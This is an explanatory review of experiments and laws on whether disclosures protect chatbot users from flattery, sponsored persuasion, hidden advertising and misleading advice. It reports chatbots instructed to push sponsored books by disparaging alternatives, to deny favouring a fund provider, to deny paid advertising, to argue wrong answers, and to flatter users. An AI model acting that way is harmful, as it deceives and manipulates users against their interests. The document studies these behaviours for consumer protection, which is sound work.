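These explanations suggest different remedies. If people think they have earned the praise, a better-worded warning might help. If they don't want to argue with themselves, the chatbot could help by asking how the other person saw the quarrel. In Cheng's experiments, the flattering replies mentioned the other person's perspective significantly less often than the disapproving ones. Ibrahim and her co-authors favour changes of this kind, such as having the chatbot ask questions before it offers any judgement.

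### Telling users why the chatbot flatters them

The banners in Ibrahim's trial described what the chatbot might do but didn't explain why. The company could add, "We trained this chatbot on users' ratings, and users give higher ratings to answers that agree with them." If it also designed the chatbot to keep people subscribed, it could disclose that too. The trial tested neither statement, so it doesn't show whether telling people what a chatbot is optimized for would protect them better than warning them about the resulting behavior.

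Telling users what a chatbot is optimized for might protect them from persuasion. A user who learns that its training rewarded agreement can attribute its praise to that training, which makes it harder to believe she earned the praise. Learning that a company profits when she returns could also change how she interprets the chatbot's sympathy, as Friestad and Wright's model predicts for any tactic that people come to recognize. In the British political trial, people who saw the chatbot's instructions resisted more.

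A user warned about a chatbot's flattery might still enjoy the praise, or take the mention of users' ratings as a recommendation. A trial could distinguish these possibilities by comparing a banner that says the chatbot tends to flatter with one that also describes its training and another that adds the business motive.

Such a trial should also follow people for longer than eight turns. The participants in Ibrahim's experiment had no history with the chatbot, whereas someone who talks to a companion app every evening may feel attached to it and resent a warning more than the flattery. However, both tendency warnings made people say they were less likely to use the chatbot again for similar questions. Over months, that effect could become more important than the warnings' effect on any one conversation. If people did return less often, even a warning that failed to protect them during a conversation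 could reduce how much flattery they received. The experiment measured only their intention, and a company that depends on returning users would have little reason to find out whether they follow through.

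## Trials that disclosed a chatbot's commercial interest

People who use a shopping or banking chatbot, unlike those who use a flattering one, are usually undecided and want help choosing. In two large trials, disclosing a commercial interest made little or no measurable difference to what people chose. The notices disclosed that someone wanted to sell them something or stood to gain, but did little to help them work out which parts of the advice to distrust.

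### Choosing a book with a persuasive chatbot

Salvi and colleagues recruited 2,012 Americans who regularly read ebooks. Each person picked one book from a catalogue of 5,495 real titles, expecting to receive it. Some used an ordinary search page, while others talked to a chatbot that showed five books at a time. The software randomly marked one book in five as sponsored, so sponsored books were on average no better or worse than the rest. Someone choosing blindly would pick a sponsored book 20% of the time.

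The search page listed sponsored books first without saying so. One version of the chatbot did the same and described every book neutrally. Three other versions had instructions to persuade people to pick the sponsored books. The first hid the sponsorship. The second disclosed it, with a warning that the chatbot would promote some products and a "Sponsored" label beside each sponsored book. The third hid it and had instructions to be subtle enough that nobody would suspect anything.

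After choosing, people said whether they had noticed any bias and whether they would rather have the book or $1. The researchers then explained the experiment and let them change their decision about taking the book or the $1.

| Version | Picked a sponsored book | Noticed bias | Kept the book | Change after the explanation (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search page | 22.4% | 11.7% | 33.1% | −1.2 |
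| Chatbot, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 10.7% | 30.3% | −3.2 |
| Persuasive chatbot, undisclosed | 61.2% | 22.3% | 37.6% | −5.2 |
| Persuasive chatbot, disclosed | 55.5% | 39.9% | 38.7% | −5.0 |
| Persuasive chatbot, subtle | 40.7% | 14.6% | 38.2% | −5.2 |

Replacing the search page with a neutral chatbot made no significant difference. Instructing the chatbot to persuade raised sponsored choices by 34.4 points, and the disclosure removed 5.7 of those points, or about a sixth.

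That drop was not significant, but the labels could still be quite useful. The researchers planned the trial to detect differences of about 10 points. After they corrected for ten comparisons, the interval ran from a fall of 15.2 points to a rise of 3.8. The largest fall in that range would remove about 44% of what persuasion had added, slightly less than the reduction Orchinik and Rand estimated for their political warnings.

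The interval also does not reflect that the researchers ran the undisclosed version in January 2026 and the disclosed one in February, with separately recruited participants. Any difference between the two groups of shoppers could have hidden part of the labels' effect or added to it.

The chatbot searched the catalogue for books that matched each request, and which of them were sponsored was random, so picking a sponsored book was not a mistake. Someone who saw and understood the label and still liked the sound of the book had no strong reason to choose another. The trial therefore measures how much disclosure reduced the chatbot's influence, but not whether disclosure saved anyone from a bad purchase.

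### What the label did not mark

To find out how the chatbots persuaded people, Salvi and his co-authors had three language models classify the tactics in each book description. The persuasive chatbot without a disclosure used exaggerated praise 96 percentage points more often for sponsored books than for the others. It also connected sponsored books with the reader's tastes 65 points more often, and wrote an average of 67 more words about each one.

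The chatbot also made the other books sound worse. It was 55 percentage points more likely to attach caveats or warnings to an unsponsored book, and 42 points more likely to give it a flat, minimal description. People were more likely to choose a sponsored book when the chatbot described the alternatives in these ways. Extra praise for the sponsored book did not predict their choices, perhaps because nearly every conversation contained it. The chatbot adapted its tactics to each conversation, so these patterns do not prove that any one tactic caused the choices.

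If disparaging the alternatives did matter, it would help explain why the labels achieved so little. A "Sponsored" label gives a shopper a reason to discount the praise for one book, but it doesn't tell her that the chatbot has deliberately made the other four sound dull. She can see those four on the screen, but she has to judge them by the chatbot's descriptions. The researchers had also asked participants not to look the books up elsewhere, which a real shopper could do.

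The trial did not test a more informative notice, such as "We have instructed this chatbot to make sponsored books sound better than the others." It also did not test having the shop show the publisher's description of every book next to the chatbot's.

The disclosed chatbot used much the same tactics as the undisclosed one, but it also sometimes presented sponsorship as a sign that a book was good or relevant. In the experiments Sah reviewed, the blogger's readers drew a similar conclusion on their own, taking a payment as evidence of expertise. A chatbot can suggest that conclusion to every shopper who sees the label, but in this trial the descriptions that did so were not significantly more successful.

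### Secrecy made the chatbot less persuasive

The subtle chatbot sold fewer sponsored books than the other two persuasive versions, because hiding its aim limited what it could do. It was instructed to keep descriptions similar in length, and the difference in length between sponsored and unsponsored books' descriptions shrank from 67 words to 29. It also appealed less often to the reader's tastes. In a statistical analysis, differences in tactics and language accounted for over 90% of the sales gap between the subtle chatbot and the more forceful undisclosed one. People noticed bias in the subtle version about as rarely as they did on the search page.

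The disclosed chatbot therefore sold more sponsored books than the subtle, secret one, by 14.8 points. This suggests how a disclosure rule could backfire. A bookshop that had kept its chatbot subtle for fear of a scandal might let it push harder once the law required sponsored books to be labeled, much as Cain's advisers exaggerated more after disclosing their incentive. The trial did not test how companies would respond. Most shoppers also failed to notice bias in the forceful, undisclosed chatbot, so a company that worried only about its customers' reactions might not have kept its chatbot subtle in the first place.

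### Did warned shoppers understand what was happening?

Only 39.9% of the people who saw the warning and labels said they had noticed bias. Those who had were usually right about where it was, since on average 87% of the books they named were sponsored. The researchers combined both measures into a single score, counting anyone who noticed nothing as zero. The score was 17.9% for the persuasive chatbot without disclosure, 35.1% for the same chatbot with disclosure, and 9.5% for the subtle one.

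Salvi and colleagues suggest that people saw the labels without connecting them to the way the chatbot was arguing. That is plausible, but their survey had a question about "bias" and none about whether people had seen the labels. A shopper who had read the warning might reasonably think that a chatbot which openly promotes certain books is advertising, not biased, so the other 60% had not necessarily missed the disclosure.

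After the researchers explained the experiment and identified the sponsored books, the share of people who kept their book instead of taking $1 fell by about 5 points in all three persuasive versions. In the disclosed group, 23 people switched from the book to the dollar and 3 switched from the dollar to the book. If the warning had already told this group everything that mattered to them, the explanation should have changed fewer minds there than among people who had received no warning.

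However, the explanation did add something new by presenting the experiment as a study of manipulation by AI, which sounds worse than a "Sponsored" label. Some people may have switched because they thought the researchers expected it. The figures include everyone in each group, even people who had picked an unsponsored book and had less reason to reconsider. Most people who had kept their book still kept it, so they either did not mind the persuasion or wanted the book anyway.

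### A bank's chatbot and a fund that is always worse

*AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026) gave investors a choice with a clearly worse option, which researchers need in order to test whether disclosure prevents bad choices. In each of six periods, each investor received 100 units of experimental money and decided how much to put into an index fund. The investor then chose between two providers whose funds followed the same imaginary index but charged different fees. Provider A took 2 units from each payment and 9% of the final value. Provider B took 6 units from each payment and 3% of the final value.

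Both funds grow at the same rate, so the better one is whichever leaves more of each payment after fees. For a payment of x, the investor keeps

(x − 2) × 0.91 with A, and (x − 6) × 0.97 with B.

The two are equal when x is about 66.7. Someone who pays in 50 keeps 43.68 with A and 42.68 with B, so A is better. Someone who pays in 100 keeps 89.18 with A and 91.18 with B, so B is better. For a given amount, one provider leaves the investor with less whatever the index does, but it takes some arithmetic to see which.

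Of 300 investors who received no advice, 63.7% chose the better provider. Other investors talked to a chatbot built on GPT-5 mini before choosing, and a random draw decided which provider it would promote. The researchers presented the chatbot to 600 of them only as an AI adviser. They presented it to another 600 as the bank's own chatbot and disclosed that another participant, playing the bank, would receive a bonus that depended on the investor's choice. Two more groups talked to human advisers and received a similar disclosure about the adviser's bonus.

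| Adviser | Chose the better provider when the adviser promoted it | Chose the better provider when the adviser promoted the worse one |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral chatbot | 87.2% | 34.4% |
| Bank's chatbot, interest disclosed | 90.0% | 35.2% |
| Ordinary person, interest disclosed | 80.1% | 48.8% |
| Professional adviser, interest disclosed | 82.2% | 38.4% |

The neutral chatbot raised good choices by 23.6 points compared with no advice when it promoted the better provider, and cut them by 29.3 points when it promoted the worse one. Greubel and colleagues had predicted that disclosing the bank's interest would weaken both effects, but disclosure did not significantly weaken either.

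This result is more precise than the one for book labels. The difference between the two columns measures how much an adviser shifts people's choices towards whatever it promotes. This effect was 52.8 points for the neutral chatbot and 54.8 for the bank's. The reported standard errors imply an interval for the change of about −7 to +11 points. Presenting the chatbot as the bank's and disclosing the bonus therefore reduced its effect by at most about a seventh, if at all.

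Chatbots also swayed people who could choose well alone. Among investors who had invested enough for B to be the better choice, 87.7% chose it without advice. When a chatbot promoted A, only about 48% chose B, whether or not the researchers had disclosed the chatbot's commercial interest. Some of these investors may have reached the right answer by a shortcut, such as always choosing the lower percentage fee, and so had no calculation to support their choice when the chatbot argued for A.

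### Why the bank's disclosure may have been easy to ignore

The investors learned that the bank's bonus depended on their choice, but not which provider would earn it the bonus. A rational investor would therefore give the advice less weight, but she would not know in which direction to correct it. She might guess that the chatbot was promoting the provider that paid the bank, but the chatbot would not have confirmed this, because it was instructed never to admit that it favoured a provider.

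The timing of the disclosure may also have mattered. It appeared in the general instructions, before investors decided how much to invest, and the comprehension questions did not cover it. Investors rated the advice's influence on them at 3.39 out of 5 with either chatbot, and were about equally satisfied with it (3.87 with the bank's chatbot and 3.93 with the neutral one). The sycophancy banners in Ibrahim's trial at least lowered people's opinion of the chatbot, but the bank's disclosure seems not to have done so, perhaps because many investors had forgotten it or never thought it important.

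Alternatively, the disclosure may have made people more cautious, but the bank's name may have offset this effect. The researchers changed the chatbot's apparent owner and its financial interest together. Investors may have thought that a bank's assistant would know more about funds, much as patients trusted the surgeon who mentioned his specialty. The bonus also went to a real participant, so some investors may have followed the advice because they were reluctant to deny someone a reward, as Sah and her co-authors found with human advisers. Testing these explanations would require a bank's chatbot with no bonus to disclose and a neutral chatbot whose owner disclosed one.

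The researchers also ran the treatments one after another, and the groups differed in age, occupation and where people came from. Adjusting for such differences barely changed the results.

The stakes were also small. By my calculation, an investor who put in all 100 units each period would lose only about 6 pence on average by choosing the worse provider, so participants had little reason to distrust the chatbot and do the arithmetic themselves. People investing their own savings have more reason to check, since a small difference in annual fees can grow into a large loss over 30 years. The products they choose between are also more complicated and harder to compare.

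An investor who knew how the experiment worked would have ignored the recommendation, because a random draw had decided it. She could still have asked the chatbot to explain the fees and then done the calculations herself. Averaged over good and bad recommendations, 62.6% of people with the bank's chatbot chose the better provider, about the same as with no advice. The model was right 99% of the time when the researchers asked it which provider was better without telling it to promote one.

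### Advertisements woven into answers

Users can accept or reject a sponsored book or fund as a separate item, but a chatbot can also work a product into an answer about something else. For *GenAI Advertising*, Tang, Sun and colleagues (2024) built a chatbot that did this. It inferred each user's interests and personality from the conversation, chose a matching product and mentioned it where it seemed relevant. In Inside Retail's *Has a chatbot slipped an ad into its response*, two of the researchers give the example of the chatbot answering a request for a diet and exercise plan by suggesting a particular calorie-tracking app.

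The 179 participants used the chatbot for tasks such as planning meals and drafting a cover letter. They thought the study was about the chatbot's personality. About a third got no advertisements, a third got hidden ones, and a third got ones with a small blue "Sponsored" link at the bottom right of the reply. Clicking the link showed which products the chatbot had advertised and the profile it had built of the user.

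About half of the people who were shown the link said they had not noticed it, and a handful clicked on it. Many participants noticed that the chatbot named brands but did not realize that these were advertisements. Some thought it mentioned a company because the company was popular, and others thought the product links were references that made the answer more trustworthy.

This may be why hidden advertisements did not harm the chatbot's reputation. With GPT-4o, participants rated the version with hidden advertisements as more credible and helpful than the version without advertisements. Adding the link lowered the ratings. Each combination of model and version had only about 30 participants, so these differences are uncertain. The study measured participants' opinions and what they said had influenced them, but not their purchases, so it cannot show whether the link protected anyone from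 a bad purchase.

About 18 participants asked the chatbot about the advertisements, far more than clicked on the link. One participant complained that the chatbot had denied being paid to advertise. A label outside the conversation is much less useful if the chatbot contradicts it. Other researchers have tested whether deployed models admit to sponsorship when asked.

Other participants told the chatbot to leave the products out. GPT-4o generally did so, while the older GPT-3.5 often kept mentioning them. One participant found a sentence in her cover letter that praised a design platform as part of her own experience as a teacher. A label on the whole reply would not have shown her which sentence to delete. She would have had to recognize the advertisement herself or click the link to find out which product to look for.

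### What users could do with each disclosure

| Trial | What the disclosure told users | When they saw it | How they could act on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Books | The chatbot would promote some books, and which ones | Before shopping and beside each sponsored book | Pick one of the unsponsored books, using the chatbot's less attractive descriptions |
| Funds | The bank's bonus depended on their choice | In the instructions, before the advice | Pick the other provider, without knowing which one paid the bank |
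| Advertisements in answers | A reply contained sponsored content | Below the reply | Ask the chatbot to remove the product, or edit it out |

In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's trial, a card that stated both the political chatbot's position and its method roughly halved the chatbot's influence. The commercial disclosures were less informative. The label for sponsored books came closest, because it identified the products the chatbot was meant to sell, but it did not explain how the chatbot would make the alternatives less appealing.

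People in the political trial could also keep their earlier opinions if they distrusted the chatbot's arguments. A shopper who distrusts a chatbot's recommendation still has to choose a book, and most of what she knows about the books came from the chatbot. This difference may explain why political notices worked better, although the trials also differed in their wording, participants and outcomes.

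If this explanation is right, a commercial disclosure would protect people better when paired with information that the seller had not slanted. In the book trial, this could be a neutral description of every title. With neutral descriptions, only 26.8% of people picked a sponsored book, even though the chatbot listed those books first and disclosed nothing. For the funds, investors would have little need for the chatbot's opinion if a calculator showed what they would keep with each provider.

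Greubel and colleagues propose going further than disclosure. They say a firm should not recommend a product that always leaves the customer with less money than another with the same benefits, unless the firm records a reason specific to that customer. This rule would protect people who never read the disclosure, but it works only where someone can prove that one product is worse, which nobody could do for novels.

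## Whether warnings make users more discerning or only more distrustful

Most trials of political, commercial and sycophancy notices count a notice as successful if the chatbot had less influence on the people who saw it. Reducing its influence protects people only if its advice was bad. For example, when the chatbot in Greubel and colleagues' study promoted the better fund provider, a warning that made investors ignore the chatbot would have cost some of them money.

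### One hundred pieces of advice

Suppose a chatbot gives a user 100 pieces of advice, 80 right and 20 wrong, and she accepts them all. If accepting wrong advice and rejecting right advice both count as mistakes, she makes 20. One warning makes her a quarter less likely to accept any of the chatbot's advice. Another makes her a quarter less likely to accept wrong advice and has no effect on right advice.

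| | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted | Mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No warning | 80 of 80 | 20 of 20 | 20 |
| Warning that reduces all acceptance | 60 of 80 | 15 of 20 | 35 |
| Warning that reduces acceptance of wrong advice only | 80 of 80 | 15 of 20 | 15 |

The blanket warning reduces the chatbot's influence by 25%, while the selective warning reduces it by only 5%. A trial that measured only influence would make the blanket warning look better, even though it adds 15 mistakes and the selective warning removes 5. A trial that used only wrong advice would show no difference between them, because the user accepts 15 of the 20 wrong pieces with either warning.

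Blanket distrust can still help her on balance. It stops her from following 5 pieces of wrong advice but also 20 pieces of right advice, so she benefits if following a piece of wrong advice does more than four times as much harm as missing a piece of right advice. That may be true of some medical questions. The benefit also depends on how often the chatbot is wrong. If half its advice were wrong, she would make 50 mistakes with or without the blanket warning, and if 80 pieces were wrong, the warning would reduce her mistakes from 80 to 65.

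### Warnings about a chatbot that was correcting errors

*Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) tested warnings on people whose beliefs a chatbot was trying to correct. The 2,144 American participants each held at least one of six beliefs that orthodox academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves. GPT-4.1, instructed not to make up evidence, argued for the economists' view over three rounds.

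Before the conversation, a quarter of the participants read nothing about bias. Another quarter read that AI systems may be biased despite their developers' efforts. The third group read that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards the party they opposed, so Democrats read about right-wing sources and Republicans about left-wing ones. The last group read the same warning and facts about the politics of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and saw a photograph of him with a politician from the opposing party.

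Agreement with the mistaken belief fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4 among people who saw no warning, by 0.93 among those who read the shorter partisan warning, and by 0.86 among those who read the longer one. The longer warning thus reduced persuasion by 28% (interval 16% to 40%). Without a warning, 34.4% of people gave up the belief entirely, compared with 22.1% after the longer warning. The same figures would have looked like protection if the chatbot had been spreading falsehoods instead of correcting one.

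People who read the longer warning wrote more and argued more. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr also found more counterarguing after their intent disclosure, but the people who read the longer warning used their objections to defend a mistake. "Mistake" here means disagreement with orthodox economists, which is a less certain standard than the answer to an arithmetic problem.

The partisan warnings reduced persuasion whether or not a person's mistaken belief matched their own party's position. People were told which way the chatbot supposedly leaned, so they could have doubted only arguments that leaned that way, but they seem to have treated the alleged bias as a reason to doubt the chatbot in general.

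DiGiuseppe and Robison's general note about bias had no detectable effect, and the reported standard error implies that it reduced persuasion by at most about a sixth. Orchinik and Rand's general warning seems to have reduced persuasion much more. It told people that AI can be made to manipulate them, whereas DiGiuseppe and Robison's note mentioned developers' efforts to correct bias, which may have been reassuring. The longer partisan warning also slightly lowered trust in AI chatbots (d = −0.10) and made people less willing to let AI challenge their opinions again (d = −0.20), so they might miss later corrections too. Orchinik and Rand's warning did not significantly change trust.

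The chatbot argued only for the economists' view, so the experiment cannot show whether warned people would have rejected bad arguments even more often than good ones.

### Lessons and reminders tested on right and wrong answers

In *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, Puppart and Aru (2025) gave 36 Estonian school students eight maths puzzles, each with an answer from ChatGPT. Four of the answers were wrong. Nineteen of the students had first spent about four minutes reading how ChatGPT predicts text, what mistakes it makes and how to use it well. The other 17 had read only a short introduction to ChatGPT.

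| | Short introduction | Full lesson |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted wrong answers | 55.9% | 48.7% |
| Accepted right answers | 80.9% | 63.2% |

Only the fall in acceptance of right answers was statistically significant. At these rates, a user who received 80 right and 20 wrong pieces of advice would make about 26 mistakes after the introduction and 39 after the lesson.

With so few students, these rates are very uncertain. The reported figures imply that the lesson could have reduced acceptance of wrong answers by as much as 27 percentage points or increased it by as much as 13, so the data don't fully support the paper's title. Students who read the lesson felt better informed about how ChatGPT works, but the experiment found no evidence that this helped them tell right answers from wrong ones.

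Taking longer to decide did not clearly help either. Students who spent longer on wrong answers rejected more of them, but the same was true of right answers. Of the 69 times students rejected a wrong answer, they went on to solve the puzzle correctly only 22 times.

Other studies of lessons and reminders have had mixed results. Puppart and Aru cite a 2023 experiment by Morrill and Noetel in which a five-minute text made people less likely to accept wrong advice from an AI and less likely to reject correct advice. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) reports that an AI literacy intervention improved how students managed their use of a language model in a science task. But TRR 318, a German research centre, describes two experiments by Tobias Peters and Ingrid Scharlau in which people classified geometric shapes with advice from an AI that gradually became less accurate. Urging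 them to be sceptical did not improve their performance and tended to make it worse.

A larger experiment tested a reminder much like the ones chatbots already display. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, had 400 people answer two logic questions from a law school entrance test and estimate the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in two jars. People answered alone, saw advice from GPT-4o that was good or bad at random, and answered again. For some, the advice ended with a reminder to verify it and adapt it to the problem. Others saw the model's uncertain words highlighted, or got an explanation and had to work out the recommended answer from it.

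To measure discernment, Bo and her co-authors looked only at cases where the advice differed from the person's first answer, and calculated

share of good advice followed / share of bad advice followed.

In the example with 100 pieces of advice, this ratio is 1 with either no warning or the blanket warning, and 1.33 with the selective one. On the logic questions, people who saw the reminder followed more good advice and less bad advice than people who saw plain advice, and their ratio was significantly higher. The reminder did not significantly improve the ratio on the jars. The highlighting and the indirect explanations made people reject more bad advice on the logic questions, but people also seemed to reject more good advice.

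The result for the reminder is encouraging, but it was one success among several comparisons, and none of the three methods significantly improved people's final answers. Ratios can also mislead. If a warning reduced acceptance of good advice from 90% to 70% and of bad advice from 60% to 40%, the ratio would rise from 1.5 to 1.75, but d′, a signal detection measure of discrimination that researchers have applied to prebunking games, would fall from about 1.0 to 0.8. The reminder's result on the logic questions avoids this problem because acceptance of good advice went up.

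### An assistant that is always wrong

People might also learn whom to distrust from experience. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested this in four experiments. Participants answered 30 questions on topics such as physics and probability, then discussed five of them with an adviser. In the first four conversations, some people's assistant always argued for the right answer, while others' always argued for a wrong one. In the fifth, the assistant argued against whatever answer the person had given.

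The table shows how often the assistant won that last argument. In the first two experiments, the person felt unsure about the last question. In the third, the person had answered it correctly and confidently, so the assistant always argued for a wrong answer.

| Last question | Learned the right answer after each conversation | Assistant previously right | Assistant previously wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
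| Unsure | Yes | 95% | 61% |
| Unsure | No | 90% | 89% |
| Confident and correct | Yes | 67% | 21% |
| Confident and correct | No | 38% | 48% |

Without feedback, an assistant that had been wrong every time was about as persuasive as one that had been right every time. (The difference between 38% and 48% was not significant.) The instructions warned participants that the assistant "may not always be correct" and told them to think critically. Every group got this warning, so the experiments don't show whether it helped. Even with it, nearly half of the people in the third experiment were willing to give up a correct answer they had felt sure of.

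With feedback, people learned how much to trust the assistant, but not which of its arguments to believe. On the last question in the first experiment, it persuaded 82% of people when arguing for a wrong answer and 76% when arguing for a right one, which was not a significant difference. A good record even misled people in the third experiment, where two-thirds of those whose assistant had always been right accepted a wrong answer from it.

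People did show some discernment on questions they felt confident about. In the first two experiments combined, the assistant won 84% of its disagreements when it was right and 57% when it was wrong in the first conversation, before it had a track record. A user may therefore be able to catch a chatbot's mistakes about her own job but not about a disease she has never heard of, and she is more likely to ask about the disease.

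Even people who noticed that the assistant was unreliable could not tell why. After four wrong answers with feedback, they rated it about equally likely that the assistant had made errors (5.7 out of 7) and that someone had told it to mislead them (5.9). In fact, the researchers had told it to. An intent disclosure would have given people information they could not work out from the conversation. Jones and colleagues did not test one, but their results suggest that a notice could be useful where users never find out which answers were wrong, if it distinguishes misleading assistants from honest ones, which an identical caution on every assistant cannot do.

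### Trust, warmth and the habit of checking

General suspicion of a chatbot helps users when its answer is wrong but hurts them when it is right. Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) measured both effects in *The Decision to Verify*. They asked 199 people six difficult factual questions and showed them a chatbot's answers, three of which were wrong. Participants could search the web or consult other chatbots, and a browser extension recorded the sites they visited.

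People who trusted chatbots more did better when the chatbot was right and worse when it was wrong, and the two effects cancelled out. People were also much more likely to reject an answer when they thought the question was difficult for the chatbot, whether or not the answer was right. Overall, these doubts were associated with slightly lower accuracy, even though half of the chatbot's answers were wrong. The difference would probably have been larger with a more accurate chatbot.

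Familiarity with AI looked more promising. People who said they knew more about chatbots and related terms did better when the chatbot was wrong and not significantly worse when it was right, which is the pattern a good warning should produce. But the researchers did not assign anyone to learn about AI, so other differences between these people and the rest may explain the result.

Half of the participants had a chatbot that praised their questions and used emojis. They were significantly more likely to agree with its wrong answers, and Yazan and colleagues conclude that warmth increases over-reliance. But their odds of agreeing with right answers also roughly doubled, an estimate that narrowly missed significance. Warmth may have made people agree more with the chatbot whether it was right or wrong, which is the opposite of the effect of a blanket warning.

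People were also not significantly more likely to visit ordinary websites when the chatbot was wrong. Eighty-two visited them for all six questions, and 63 never did. A reminder to verify would be redundant for the first group and would have to change a settled habit in the second. Visiting these sites did not predict better answers, although the researchers had deliberately chosen questions with misleading search results.

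The same team found a less reassuring result about AI literacy in a different task. In *Personalized to Persuade*, Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026) asked 407 British adults to decide whether to approve a flood-defence budget that experts recommended for a fictional city. An assistant then argued that the experts had exaggerated the risks. The assistant was either warm or neutral, and it explained its arguments either plainly or with analogies from the participant's work, studies or hobbies.

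The plain, neutral version reduced confidence in the experts the most. In every version, between 54% and 60% of the people who had approved the budget changed their minds. People who rated their AI literacy more highly were more likely to side with the assistant, even though they trusted its competence less. Neither the experts nor the assistant had a correct answer, so siding with the assistant was not necessarily a mistake. But the result suggests that people can think less of an AI without following it less, as happened with the sycophancy banners.

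An early experiment suggests that a description can easily change how much people trust a chatbot. Pataranutaporn, Liu and Finn (2023), in *Influencing human–AI interaction by priming beliefs about AI can increase perceived trustworthiness*, told people that a mental-health chatbot had caring motives, manipulative motives or none. Those who thought it was caring found it more trustworthy, empathetic and effective. Everyone had used the same chatbot, so the three descriptions could not all have been accurate. DiGiuseppe and Robison later showed that descriptions of a chatbot can affect what people believe as well as how they rate it.

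Zewe reports in *Is AI in the eye of the beholder?* that the descriptions also changed how people wrote to the chatbot. One of the researchers points out in MIT News that this changes the chatbot's replies too. A warned user might therefore get different advice, as well as judging it differently. The researchers also caution that such descriptions could deceive people about an AI's motives. For example, a company could raise trust in a bad chatbot just by calling it caring.

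### What a trial needs to measure discernment

To measure discernment, researchers need both good and bad advice, a way to tell which is which, and a group that sees no warning. They should also randomize which questions each participant gets good advice on, so that bad advice does not fall mostly on the harder ones. Few trials of AI notices meet these conditions.

| Trial | Notice | Advice |
|---|---|---|
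| Rauchfleisch and Jungherr | The chatbot's instructions to persuade | Political arguments, with no agreed right answer |
| Orchinik and Rand | AI can persuade and mislead | Political arguments, with no agreed right answer |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | The chatbot may agree with users who are wrong | Approval of the user's conduct, right or wrong unknown |
| Salvi and colleagues | The chatbot promotes sponsored books | Books sponsored at random, neither right nor wrong |
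| DiGiuseppe and Robison | The chatbot leans towards the other party | Right only, by economists' standards |
| Bo and colleagues | Verify this advice | Right and wrong |
| Greubel and colleagues | The bank gains from the investor's choice | Right and wrong |

Research on human advisers has a similar gap. In Sah and Feiler's study, advisers lost trust when they disclosed a conflict of interest, but they gave only good advice, so the study couldn't test whether disclosure helps people tell good advice from bad.

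Only one AI trial in the table, by Greubel and colleagues, both disclosed an interest behind the advice and included right and wrong recommendations. The disclosure hardly changed how often investors followed either kind, so it made them neither more discerning nor more distrustful in general.

The effect of a warning also depends on how often the advice is right. In several of these experiments half the advice was wrong, and at that rate a blanket warning causes no extra mistakes in the simple example. With a chatbot that is right 80% of the time, the same warning nearly doubles the mistakes. Researchers can avoid this problem by reporting separately how often users accept right advice and how often they accept wrong advice, so that others can work out the effect for a more or less accurate assistant.

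Sycophancy is harder to test, because nobody can easily establish who was right in a real quarrel. Researchers could instead use written conflicts in which independent readers agree about who was at fault. Participants would imagine being one of the people involved, and in half the cases that person would be in the wrong. A sycophantic chatbot would take the participant's side every time. A good warning would make participants doubt the chatbot's approval when they were in the wrong, without making them apologize for things they had not done.

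## What deployed assistants disclose, and what is known of its effect

Outside experiments, people see only the notices that the law requires and whatever else companies choose to publish. Most chatbot laws require companies to tell users they are talking to an AI, which made little difference in most of the experiments on political persuasion. Companies publish more about how they want their assistants to behave, but mostly in long documents that users have to look for.

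### What the law requires

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required companies that provide AI systems to make sure people know when they are interacting directly with AI, unless this would be obvious to someone "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect" (European Commission, *Article 50*). The Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 AI Act* advises companies to interpret this exception narrowly. A shopper who knows that an assistant is AI may still not know that it has instructions to sell her particular products, and this rule does not require anyone to tell her.

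The European Union's rules on political advertising, *Regulation (EU) 2024/900* (2024), come closer to an incentive disclosure. They have applied in full since October 2025. According to *Transparency & Targeting of Political Advertising Regulation*, a guide from the Irish media regulator Coimisiún na Meán, a political advertisement needs a clear label and a public notice giving the sponsor, the election or referendum, the amount paid and any targeting techniques. If a campaign's chatbot counts as political advertising, voters could find out who paid for it. The required items do not include the chatbot's instructions. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr quoted their own chatbot's instructions on the card that roughly halved its influence.

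New York and California have passed laws on companion chatbots, which can hold a continuing, human-like relationship with a user. New York's *General Business Law Section 1702* (2025) requires reminders for users of all ages, while California's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) requires regular reminders only for users the company knows are minors. A newer California act, *SB 1119* (2026, reproduced by GovBuddy), replaces those reminders with broader rules for children.

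| Rule | Applies from | Who must receive the notice | What it must tell them |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | August 2026 | People interacting with AI, unless it is obvious | That it is AI |
| EU political advertising regulation | October 2025 | People who see a political advertisement | Who paid, how much, for which vote, and any targeting |
| New York, section 1702 | November 2025 | All users of AI companions | That they are not talking to a human, at the start and every three hours |
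| California, SB 243 | January 2026 | Users whom the chatbot would otherwise mislead | That it is AI |
| California, SB 243 | January 2026 | Known minors | That it is AI and that they should take a break, every three hours |
| California, SB 1119 | July 2027 | Children | That it is AI, repeated in long conversations, and which content is advertising |

SB 1119 removes the older reminder requirement for minors, but its own requirement does not start until July 2027. Most California acts take effect on 1 January after the governor signs them, so state law may not require these reminders between January and July 2027.

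California's legislators considered a rule about what companion chatbots are optimized for. An earlier version of SB 243 required companies to take reasonable steps to stop a chatbot from encouraging people to use it more, and to give every user reminders, according to an analysis by the California Senate Judiciary Committee. The final act includes neither requirement.

Both states have since restricted chatbots' flattery of children. Under SB 1119, companies must take reasonable measures to prevent excessive praise and to stop chatbots from discouraging breaks. OpenAI supported the bill (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media*). New York's law, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed on 28 October, is stricter (Levy, 2026, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*). From January 2027, it bans "flattery or sycophancy"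 towards minors, along with replies that put engagement ahead of a chatbot's safety guardrails (New York State Senate, 2026, *S. 9051--B*). It doesn't define either term, so the attorney general and the courts will have to decide when praise becomes illegal. The ban doesn't cover adults, and they don't get a warning about the behaviour either.

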